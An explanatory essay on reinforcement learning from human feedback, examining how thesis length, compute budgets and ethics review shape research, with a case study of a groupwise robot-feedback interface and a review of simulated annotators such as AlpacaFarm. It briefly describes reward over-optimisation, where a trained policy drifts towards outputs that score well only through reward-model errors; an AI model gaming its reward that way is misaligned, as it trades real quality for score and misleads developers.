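# How academic project structures shape which human feedback questions get studied

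## How models learn from human feedback, and what limits a university project

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. This works when someone can write the reward as a rule, as with points in a game. Nobody has such a rule for a tactful reply or a faithful summary, so RLHF trains a second model on people's judgements and uses it to supply the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, known as the RLHF Book, now describes it as one of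 several stages of training. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code.

Many questions about how models learn from human feedback are open, and researchers have studied some far more than others. One possible explanation is that university projects are short, computing power is scarce, and research on people has to pass ethics review. Other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

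### The procedure, step by step

Developers start with a language model trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They fine-tune it on good example answers until it responds to instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the next stage in statistical terms in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The model, usually called the policy at this stage of training, receives a prompt and generates two or more outputs. It draws each one at random from the continuations to which it assigns high probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A person, called the annotator, then reads the outputs and states which is better. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer themselves.

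Liu and colleagues use a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Only the prompt, the two answers and the choice are used to train the reward model. The annotator may have chosen the second answer for the correct name, for the caution or simply for the full sentence, and the reward model has to use thousands of other comparisons to infer which features mattered.

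The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for any prompt and output. To connect those numbers to people's choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt *x* and outputs *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the probability that an annotator prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

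If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator picks *A*. Equal scores give 0.5, and if *A* scores 3 more than *B*, the probability is 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the annotator in the example chose *A*, the prediction was already fairly good and the scores need little correction. If the annotator chose *B*, to which the formula gave a probability of only 0.27, the correction to the gap between the scores is almost three times as strong.

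The formula gives each output only one score, so the scores can't distinguish a lasting division between two groups of people from random error within one group. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer *A* and 27 prefer *B*, the best-fitting gap is again about 1. The gap would be the same for one person who always prefers *A* but chooses *B* by mistake 27 times in 100.

In the last step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty, so that the quantity they maximise is

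$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *y* is the policy's output, and the second term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting model, π_ref. The size of the penalty for moving depends on τ. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The score then keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the same human comparisons.

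### What researchers can vary

Researchers have to decide who judges a model's outputs. In the studies that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the annotators ranged from the researchers themselves to small groups working in person and larger groups working remotely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right choice depends on what the judgements are for. Annotators who extend the designers' views to new cases should be people likely to answer as the designers would. Annotators who supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, need relevant knowledge. Annotators who have some authority to decide on the public's behalf should be a representative sample of the public. Coyne finds that developers mix these purposes, mostly without saying so.

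Annotators' feedback also depends on what they can see. Kaufmann and colleagues recount an early experiment in which a simulated agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from the annotators' camera angle. With language models, people tend to favour an assertive answer over a factual one, since they cannot easily check facts without help. Fatigue and the wording and order of questions also affect their answers. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to an interface affect users.

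The judgement can be a comparison, a rating from 1 to 5, a ranking of several outputs, a correction or a written comment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz et al., 2024) classifies these options along nine dimensions, which concern the person, the interface or the model. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that ratings and rankings imply significantly different preferences, whether the annotators are people or AI models.

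Annotators often disagree, even in carefully run projects. OpenAI screened the annotators for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, partly for agreement with its own researchers, yet they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A developer can take the majority vote or keep the proportions of votes. Coyne's distinction applies here too, because a split vote is noise if the aim is to copy the designers' views but is what needs measuring if the aim is to learn what a community thinks.

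Researchers can also study the choices made in training, such as which pairs to show annotators, how large to make the reward model, which algorithm to use and how high to set τ. Finally, they can study what happens to users later. Annotators judge short exchanges on the spot, so no number of their comparisons can show whether someone who talks to the finished model for months ends up better informed or more dependent on it. The RLHF Book points out that outsiders also have few ways to check whether a commercial model behaves as its annotators' instructions intended.

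These choices differ greatly in the resources needed to study them. A student can compare two training algorithms on a dataset that someone else collected, and rerun the comparison overnight if it fails. To compare two interfaces, the student must recruit new people, and must also fit reward models and train policies to learn whether the interface changed the resulting model. Research on long-term users requires a model that people want to keep using, and enough time for the effects to appear.

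### Theses, doctorates and the rest of the university

The bachelor's thesis is the smallest common university research project. The University of Augsburg's *Final Theses in Computer Science* rules allow three months for a bachelor's thesis and six for a master's. The University of Basel also says that a computer science bachelor's thesis normally takes three months. These periods are common but not universal. Under the current regulations in TU Darmstadt's *Bachelor's and Master's Theses*, both kinds of computer science thesis run for 26 weeks, and students with good reasons can apply to extend that by up to half. Darmstadt's 2007 regulations gave bachelor's students three months. Students can do some preparation before the official period starts, and Augsburg advises them to contact a department one or two months ahead.

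A doctorate lasts several years, long enough to run a study, find its faults and run a better one. Universities also employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and technical staff, who hold grants that outlast any one student and work with colleagues elsewhere. A thesis can be one part of this longer programme. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers at language-technology conferences use human judges. An undergraduate, two master's students and two lead authors with more experience trained for three weeks and coded 356 papers. Even this team covered fewer papers than planned because the task proved difficult.

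University projects can also overlap with industry. Augsburg and Darmstadt both let students write a thesis with a company, and these students may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A finding about three-month theses therefore does not necessarily apply to universities in general.

### Three mechanisms

The claim that academic conditions shape the questions contains three mechanisms, and any one of them could hold without the others.

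Short projects suit work that a student can build and test in one cycle. Work with people seldom succeeds in one cycle, because the first batch of judgements tends to expose faults in the instructions. Commercial buyers plan for this. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer expecting to discard a larger share of the early batches. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month thesis, and the main training starts only after that. If project length matters, short projects are likely to favour existing datasets and simulated annotators (programs that give judgements in place of people), and rarely to return to the same participants.

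Small compute budgets push researchers towards small models. According to the RLHF Book, a single test run in research on reinforcement learning at scale can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time, and even 10,000 hours is almost fourteen months on one processor. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a large "compute divide" between universities and companies, but notes that some academic teams have reproduced industrial advances with limited resources. It is still hard to know whether a result from a small model holds for a large one. Free computing time would not help with the separate problem of paying annotators. The RLHF Book puts serious budgets for human data at $100,000 to $1 million, beyond the reach of most groups that publish their models openly.

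Ethics review favours brief, low-risk sessions. Research that collects information about living people generally needs human-subjects review, which in the United States is done by an institutional review board (IRB). A month of intimate conversation with a chatbot raises many more concerns than half an hour spent comparing harmless answers. A researcher who expects questions or delay may design the milder study from the start, in which case the board's records will show no refusal. Delays also affect short projects more, since a wait that is minor for a doctoral student can use up much of the time available for a bachelor's thesis.

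### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Researchers may study what their training equips them to study, so a computer scientist with ten years and an unlimited budget might still choose a simple model of human judgement. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) explain that their field relies on such models, including the Bradley–Terry formula, because they make learning tractable. They argue that neighbouring disciplines don't offer a ready alternative, since neuroscience is too detailed to be useful here and psychology is often too broad.

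Publication norms may also keep studies small, since an author who can publish with three annotators has little reason to recruit sixty. Mei and colleagues found a median of three annotators among papers that reported the number. None of the 284 papers in their final sample used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many judgements a study needs to detect a real effect. Only 11% mentioned the outcome of an ethics review, though this doesn't show how many studies underwent one. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, also found that authors don't fully report annotators' training and pay or how disagreements were resolved.

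Change over time is more informative than these snapshots. Mei and colleagues' automated counts imply that at ACL, a leading language-technology conference, the share of papers on generating longer texts that included human evaluation fell from about two-thirds in 2023 to 44% in 2025. There is no sign that theses became shorter or ethics rules stricter in those two years, but language models became usable as judges, and reviewers accepted them. The first mechanism could still help explain the decline, because a fixed shortage of time pushes people towards a substitute as soon as one exists.

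The last rival explanation is that supervisors shape the choice of topic. At Augsburg, departments usually list current thesis topics on their websites, and students who want something else have to propose it. The topic may then reflect the group's existing research more than the student's deadline. Funders may in turn influence supervisors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites earlier arguments that the technology industry's incentives can influence which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants and tenure.

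| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Project length | Longer projects in the same group recruit people more often and repeat their studies | Doctoral students choose the same designs as bachelor's students |
| Compute | Groups that gain large clusters take up new questions | They run the old questions on bigger models |
| Ethics review | Sessions are longer or riskier where no review applies | Company researchers outside review run equally short, mild sessions |
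| Training and interests | Questions follow the author's discipline under equal limits | The same authors change questions when a limit lifts |
| Publication norms | Designs change when a conference changes its demands | Designs stay the same after such a change |
| Supervisors | Topics follow the research group, whatever the length of the project | Topics vary with project length inside one group |

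Company research is a useful comparison because it has no thesis deadlines and much less of a shortage of compute. Its researchers can still run short of time, so the academic explanation doesn't always hold. Christiano and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons per task. On two of the tasks, an author supplied the judgements "due to time constraints".

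Testing without outside participants also happens outside thesis projects. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, ran 36 comparisons with simulated annotators and one study with 16 people. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a later review by the same two researchers, covering the literature from 2012 to 2024, found that authors had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms on people other than themselves. Project length, training and publication norms could each explain that figure, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

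Thesis regulations come closer to a natural experiment. A bachelor's student in Darmstadt has about twice as long to write a thesis as one in Augsburg or Basel, for the same degree in the same subject. If the time allowed drives the choice of question, Darmstadt's bachelor's theses on human feedback should include studies with participants more often. The comparison would still need to account for supervisors, who know how long students will have when they write their lists of topics. A list with no studies of people may reflect a professor's preferences, or years of seeing students run out of time.

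## A master's thesis on comparing groups of robot behaviours

Jan Kompatscher's master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), tests a new interface for giving feedback to simulated robots. According to Kompatscher's CV, he finished the thesis in September 2024, became a research assistant in an Aalto laboratory that November and began a doctorate there in December. Fourteen months after the thesis, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), including both of his thesis advisers, published the work in *Computer Graphics Forum* as *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

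### From pairs to groups

In ordinary preference comparison, the program chooses each pair of short clips of the robot, and the annotator can't browse the other clips or look back at earlier choices. Kompatscher's interface instead shows the annotator all the clips from a round of training at once, sorted by similarity.

The program represents each clip as a series of joint angles and positions. Two clips may show the same fall at different speeds, so the program first uses dynamic time warping to stretch one series until it lines up with the other as well as possible. It then merges the most similar clips into small groups, and those into larger groups, until all the clips belong to one tree. In the researchers' tests on ten sets of clips, these groups were more uniform in quality than groups picked from two-dimensional maps of the same clips.

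The annotator sees the tree as a ring chart, which the researchers call the exploration view. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and the segments further out are groups. Clicking an outer segment selects the whole group. Coloured curves across the middle join clips the annotator has already compared, and grey curves mark comparisons the program suggests. A second panel, the comparison view, plays the two selected groups. The annotator can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group, and then states which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

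The suggestions come from three copies of the reward model that started training from different random values. Where the copies disagree, an annotator's answer is likely to be informative. Kompatscher and colleagues score each possible pair of groups by

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r \, v_{\text{within}} + \epsilon}$$

Here *v*<sub>between</sub> measures how much the copies disagree about clips in different groups, and *v*<sub>within</sub> measures how much they disagree about clips in the same group. The ratio *r* is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program therefore favours groups of similar size where the copies agree about the clips within each group but disagree about how the groups rank against each other.

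One decision about two groups produces several preference comparisons. The program samples as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, making sure that every clip appears at least once. If the groups contain five clips and three clips, it samples five of the fifteen possible pairs. An earlier system by other researchers used every possible pair, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, their policies often got stuck at mediocre behaviour. A "preference" in their results is therefore one of these sampled pairs, and a single decision about two groups of eight counts as eight preferences.

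### The simulated evaluation

The researchers first tested the method with simulated annotators on six control tasks, such as making a robot hop forward or driving a car to a finish line. They trained five policies per method on each task. One simulated annotator judged pairs, and another judged the groups the program suggested. The third chose its own groups, as a person using the exploration view would, and spread its choices from the worst behaviour to the best.

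The paper's main result is that the third method raised the final reward by 69.3% over pairs (p = 0.009, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about nine times in a thousand if the methods were equally good). The tasks use very different reward scales, so the researchers rescaled the results before averaging them. They also report gains of 41.3% for suggested groups over pairs and 28.0% for self-chosen groups over suggested ones. These two figures add up to 69.3%, so the percentages are evidently differences on the rescaled axis rather than relative increases, which would not add up this way. The raw gains varied widely between tasks. The average reward rose from 1,221 to 2,053 for the hopping robot and from 18,059 to 18,259 for the car.

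| Simulated annotator | Average number of preferences | Gain over pairs (rescaled) | Rescaled reward when all gave equally many preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Judges suggested groups | 1,209 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Chooses its own groups | 690 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

When all three methods gave the same number of preferences, suggested groups did worse than pairs. Each preference generated from a group seems to be less useful, and groups help mainly because they produce so many. Self-chosen groups still did better than pairs, though not significantly (p = 0.08). However, the simulated annotator chose these groups by looking up their true average rewards. The researchers argue that a person exploring the clips can perceive something similar, a claim that has to be tested in the user study.

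### Ten people and one robot

For that study, the researchers recruited ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. Each spent about two hours in the lab and received a 30-euro voucher. After half an hour of practice, the participants trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper twice, once with each interface, in an order that varied between people. They gave feedback through each interface in seven three-minute rounds, for a total of 21 minutes per interface. Between rounds, the program took about two minutes to retrain its models and produce new clips, using a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card.

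The researchers told participants to prefer clips in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties, rather than judge by their own taste. Because the program could compute the true reward, the researchers could count participants' mistakes and score the finished policies. *On the Challenges and Practices of RL from Real Human Feedback* points out that real applications of RLHF generally have no such known reward.

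With the new interface, participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% when they judged pairs. Each person gave roughly 340 correct and 41 wrong preferences, compared with 178 and 26 with pairs. The new interface also led to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions. The average reward was 1,043, compared with 648, but the researchers wrote that their sample was too small to claim statistical significance. Participants rated the new interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The person who trained the best policy called it more cognitively demanding than judging pairs.

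The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) was less careful in its publicity. Its *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* opens with a 60% improvement and mentions the limited number of test subjects only further down.

The thesis abstract reports that people gave 71.2% more preferences with groups than with pairs, a smaller gain than the paper's. In the paper's chart of each participant's counts, all ten people together gave 3,807 preferences with groups and 2,039 with pairs, which is 86.7% more. The first eight gave 2,721 and 1,589, which is 71.2% more, the same as in the thesis. Kompatscher therefore probably tested eight people for the thesis and two more for the paper, both of whom gave more than twice as many preferences with groups as with pairs.

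### What ten people could settle

A sign test shows how much these results could owe to luck. It ignores the size of each person's improvement and counts only its direction, as if each participant were a coin toss. Nine of the ten gave more preferences with the new interface. The two-sided probability of a split at least that lopsided is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.02$$

For seven better policies out of ten, the same calculation gives

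$$p = 2 \times \frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.34$$

A fair coin would produce a result like the second one about a third of the time.

The finding about the number of preferences is solid. With only the first eight people, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.07, but a paired t-test, which also uses the size of each difference, gives about 0.007 for eight people and 0.001 for ten. The finding shows that experienced people produce more training data per minute with this interface, but not that they made more decisions, since one decision can yield several preferences.

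Whether the interface produces better robots is still open, and ten people had little chance of answering it. Suppose that 70% of all such users would train a better policy with groups. A sample of ten reaches significance only if at least nine of them do so, and the probability of that is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 15%. Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%. The standard approximation for the sample this requires is

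$$n \approx \left( \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.5} \right)^2 \approx 47$$

The exact test needs about two more people, bringing the total to 47. At the study's rate of two hours and 30 euros in vouchers per person, that would mean 94 hours of sessions and 1,410 euros, instead of 20 hours and 300 euros. Running four sessions a day on one computer would take twelve working days. That could fit within a six-month thesis, and a research group could probably pay the extra 1,110 euros.

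Some of the same researchers did spend about that much on another study. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a feedback interface for language models on 160 crowdworkers. Each received £6 for half an hour on their own computer, or £960 in total before any platform fees. It is much harder to find 47 people with a year's experience of reinforcement learning who can come to one laboratory. Recruitment therefore looks like a tighter limit than money, although this is only an inference from the prices.

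The researchers could have relaxed that limit, because the rule for judging Hopper is simple enough for a newcomer to follow. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recruited 250 members of the public through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. But Kompatscher and colleagues advise using well-trained, attentive people with their interface, and some of their experts gave more preferences yet ended up with worse policies. Newcomers might have needed longer practice, and their results would probably have varied more.

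### Luck in training

Much of the uncertainty comes from the training itself, so adding participants would not be the only way to reduce it. In the simulation, Hopper's final reward had a standard deviation of 471 across five runs, even though the same kind of simulated annotator judged pairs in every run. The gap between the two interfaces in the user study was only 395. Each participant trained one policy per interface, so a lucky or unlucky run could easily decide which interface scored higher for that person.

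Researchers can average out some of this luck with computer time alone, by training several policies on each person's recorded feedback. In the study described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated clips, and the researchers fitted five reward models per person and trained a separate policy with each. They found a significant difference between two learning algorithms (p < 0.006). Their question was easier to answer, though, because both algorithms could learn from the same ratings of the same clips, whereas a new interface changes the feedback itself. In Kompatscher's study, the clips in later rounds also depended on the policy trained in earlier ones, so retraining on the recorded feedback would remove only part of the luck.

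Short sessions pose the same problem for other robotics researchers. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people spent two hours each correcting a robot with two methods. The sessions were too short to retrain the robot on each person's corrections, so the researchers used a policy they had already improved with expert data. They could measure what giving corrections was like, but not how participants' own data would affect the policy over several rounds. The robot-gesture study avoided the wait by recruiting 50 people at a time and retraining between batches. This works for improving one model on pooled feedback, but it would not show how the same person does with two interfaces.

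Ethics review doesn't explain the small samples in these two studies. Kompatscher's needed no formal review under local regulations, according to the paper, and the study with eight raters was about as small even though it went through an ethics committee. Two studies can't show that review makes no difference in general.

### Whether the design would work for language models

Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their ring chart would scale to language models. A simulated robot's posture takes about 20 numbers to describe, whereas Llama 3, an open language model, uses 4,096 for each token (a word or part of a word). Even for robots, they recommend fewer than 200 clips per round. They still think letting people explore and choose could help with other kinds of output.

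Comparing language model answers would also have been slower, because a person can see at a glance that eight robots have all fallen over but has to read eight long answers one at a time. The live experiment used small networks, with two layers of 64 units each, that a consumer graphics card could retrain in two minutes. Retraining a language model would have taken too long for a participant to wait. The equipment therefore helped make robots the practical choice, although the group's expertise in visualisation would also have favoured them.

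*DxHF* presents an interface that helps people compare two text answers by breaking them into smaller parts. Shi and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 5% on average and added 18 seconds to each judgement. Accuracy rose most when people were unsure. The ring chart made feedback faster, whereas this interface made it slower but more accurate, which may be more useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

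### RLHF-Blender, a tool for larger questions

Kompatscher's thesis compared two ways of collecting one type of feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, a tool for comparing many types. An annotator can rate a clip with a slider, drag several clips into order, correct a single action, demonstrate the task or highlight the important part of an image. Researchers can switch each option on or off, and the program stores everything in a common format. Different groups could then run comparable studies without each building an interface.

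The developers wanted such studies partly to replace guesses about how reliable people are. Researchers can add reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the difference between the two scores by a number β. With a difference of 1, raising β from 1 to 2 lifts the chance of picking the better clip from 73% to 88%, while an annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. Most researchers simply assume a value. Metz and colleagues proposed measuring it and splitting it into contributions from the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training and the person:

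$$\beta = \alpha_{\text{type}}\,\beta_{\text{type}} + \alpha_{\text{task}}\,\beta_{\text{task}} + \alpha_{\text{progress}}\,\beta_{\text{progress}} + \dots$$

Five types of feedback, three tasks and three stages of training make 45 combinations, and each needs enough people to average out individual differences. The tool's developers concede that a full separation is generally infeasible. In 2023 they had not yet run a large user study with the tool and did not yet know how well it would suit other researchers' experiments.

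Two years later, several of the same researchers published *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of feedback types conducted without participants. They wrote a new program to simulate six types of feedback in ten environments. They used simulation so that they could work at a larger scale and others could reproduce the results. Kompatscher's participants judged about 200 pairs in 21 minutes. At that pace, a person would need 17 hours to produce one of the simulated datasets of 10,000 judgements. Producing one for each type and environment would take over 1,000 hours, and the researchers generated five of each.

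Descriptive feedback, a score for a cluster of similar situations and actions, generally gave the best results. The program calculated those scores from the true reward, and it is unknown whether people could supply them. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find out how noisy each type of real feedback is. RLHF-Blender was meant to make such studies possible. Its code is open, so other groups may have used it for smaller experiments, but its developers' main follow-up shows what a reward model can learn from simulated feedback and leaves open what feedback people can give.

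*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a rival platform from Tianjin University, combines an annotation tool with large datasets of crowdsourced human feedback. According to Metz and colleagues, its developers described five types of feedback but collected human data for only two. Neither project was a single student's thesis, so a thesis deadline is a poor explanation for the gap. The number of judgements the question requires explains it better.

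### Do theses drift towards interfaces?

If short projects favour work that fits into one cycle, such as building an interface, other theses on human feedback should show the same tendency. Kompatscher's thesis and five other public examples (two finished theses and three advertisements for new ones) allow a rough check. They are not a random sample, because searches turn up titles that mention human feedback and universities that put their theses online. They can show that a pattern has exceptions, but not how common the pattern is.

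The two other finished theses both recruited participants and were mainly about learning. For her master's thesis at Swansea University, *Investigating the Effect of Human-in-the-Loop Teaching on Model Performance*, Ford (2023) studied a program that plays Battleship. Twenty people each played it five times, scored its moves in a practice game and then played the retrained version five times. The program's ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.1 to 1.3 (from about 52 wins in 100 games to about 57), which could easily be chance. Ford acknowledges that everyone played the retrained version last, when they may have been tired, and she blames the short timescale for the small amount of human training and the weak conclusions. Her interface was a basic game board, which she thought was good enough.

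In his master's thesis at TU Darmstadt, *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kircher (2019) compared algorithms that combine human feedback with an ordinary reward. He tested them with simulated feedback and in several user studies. In most of the experiments with people, suggesting an action to the program worked better than judging what it had done. Like Kompatscher, Kircher continued his work after the degree, co-authoring a 2020 paper on the same subject that involved 20 participants.

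Two of the three advertisements call for very little human input. In *Data-Efficient Alignment Techniques for Text Generation Tasks*, a master's topic at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the student uses open datasets to compare algorithms that train language models mostly on the models' own outputs. The student gets access to a cluster of graphics processors, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain the lack of human input. In *Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback for Radiology Vision–Language Models*, advertised by the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), an AI model supplies the feedback for training a system that writes radiology reports. Radiologists' time is expensive, which may explain the substitution, but the advertisement gives no reason.

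The third advertisement fits the time-limit explanation worst. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Preferences* is a bachelor's topic at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The student would collect preferences from real people, first for simulated robots and then for a physical one, and compare them with those of simulated annotators. That is a lot of work with people for the smallest kind of thesis. But an advertisement shows only what a supervisor hopes for, and a student might never reach the physical robot.

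Kompatscher's project is therefore the only one of the six that is mainly about an interface. His background could explain this even if deadlines had no effect. His degree was in human–computer interaction, and three of his co-authors had published another interactive tool for tuning rewards in 2024. The Karlsruhe topic likewise extends a method that its supervisor had published the previous year or earlier. Kompatscher's CV describes his doctoral research as simulating human decision-making. So with four years available, he has moved towards modelling people, which is also a main interest of his new supervisor's laboratory.

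## Simulated annotators in place of people

Kompatscher tried his interface on simulated annotators before he recruited anyone, and many researchers never recruit people at all. They mostly use scripted teachers or prompted language models instead. A scripted teacher calculates its judgement from a reward function that the researchers already have, such as how fast a simulated robot walks. This is common in work on robots and games, where a true reward exists. Work on text has no true reward, so researchers there commonly prompt a language model to read two answers and pick the one that a crowdworker would probably prefer.

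### Scripted teachers

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true reward in each of two clips and always prefers the larger total. No person is that consistent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, therefore gave their teacher some human weaknesses. The teacher chooses between clips by the Bradley–Terry formula with the reliability β, but adds up each clip's reward as

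$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the true reward at step *t* of a clip with *H* steps, and γ imitates a short-sighted teacher who gives earlier steps less weight. When γ is 0.9, the reward ten steps before the last one counts about a third as much as the last.

Suppose two clips have total rewards of 11 and 10. A perfect teacher always chooses the first, a noisy one with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one that makes random mistakes chooses it 90% of the time. Another teacher calls close pairs a tie, and another skips pairs in which both clips are too poor to be worth comparing. Lee and colleagues switched on one weakness at a time. This let them see the effect of each, but they never tested a teacher that was both forgetful and careless.

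One paper compared two leading algorithms on simulated robots. Both learned fairly well when every label was correct, but often did badly when some were wrong. On a four-legged robot, a simulated teacher that declared ties or skipped pairs was more useful than one that always picked a winner. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### Language models as crowdworkers

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for text. Its simulator, built mostly at Stanford, prompts commercial language models such as GPT-4 to compare two answers. A thousand simulated judgements for training cost $6, compared with $300 for the same number from crowdworkers.

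GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but it was much too consistent. The researchers therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and then reversed a random 25% of the judgements. If a share *p* of the simulated annotators prefers answer *A*, the share after the reversals is on average

$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

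When 25% of simulated annotators' labels are flipped at random, a unanimous preference becomes 75%, and a 60% majority becomes 55%. The noise moves every result towards an even split without changing which answer is ahead. It can simulate carelessness, but not a bias that people share and the language models lack.

The noise was important for studying reward over-optimisation. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on real people's judgements, quality rose and then fell as training continued. The noisy simulation produced the same pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, quality did not fall, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

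To check the simulator against people, the researchers tested 34 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time. Without the added noise, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three workers on 65% of comparisons, compared with 66% for a fourth worker. The researchers then ranked the finished models in two settings, one with simulated feedback and judges and the other with people in both roles. The rank correlation was 0.98 overall and 0.94 among the models they had trained themselves.

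There were only six such models, so a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent models swapped places in the ranking. The agreement is good, but the test was small. Two methods did poorly in simulation, so the researchers never tried them with people. They therefore could not have found a method that works with people but fails with simulated annotators.

The rankings carried over from simulated annotators to people better than the models did. Dubois and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same algorithm on different feedback, then asked people to compare the resulting models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

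| Source of the training feedback | Comparisons won, according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated annotators with noise | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

The more realistic simulator was better for choosing a method but didn't help make a good model. The high rank correlation doesn't justify skipping human data altogether, though some researchers cite it as a reason to do so.

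### What researchers do now

GPT-4 and the small model that Dubois and colleagues trained are long out of date, but both techniques are still in use. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its preference labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to a hidden reward function, much as Lee and colleagues did five years earlier. AlpacaFarm was meant for trying out methods before collecting human feedback, but researchers also use language models to replace that feedback in the finished product. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) describes an early example, in which an off-the-shelf model judged summaries and the results were similar to those of RLHF.

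Simulated people now hold conversations too. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Salesforce and the University of Illinois trained models to help users over as many as 16 turns, with another language model playing the user. They estimate that one training run needs about four million replies from the simulated user.

Some old simulator settings are now treated as facts about human annotators. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between human annotators, citing AlpacaFarm and one other paper. In AlpacaFarm, 25% was the share of simulated labels that the researchers reversed. Its human annotators disagreed with the majority about a third of the time.

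### How often people take part

The best count comes from Muslimani and Taylor, who surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published from 2012 to 2024. They marked 22 as having tested people other than their own authors. One reference appears in their list under both "yes" and "no", so the true share could be almost exactly half. Nine of the 22 studies (41%) included people who weren't experts, which is one in five of all 45. None described its participants' backgrounds adequately.

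Eighteen of the 22 reported how many people took part, with a median of 19 and a range of 4 to 143. The survey excludes work on language models and papers that appeared only as preprints, so these figures describe published research on robots and games.

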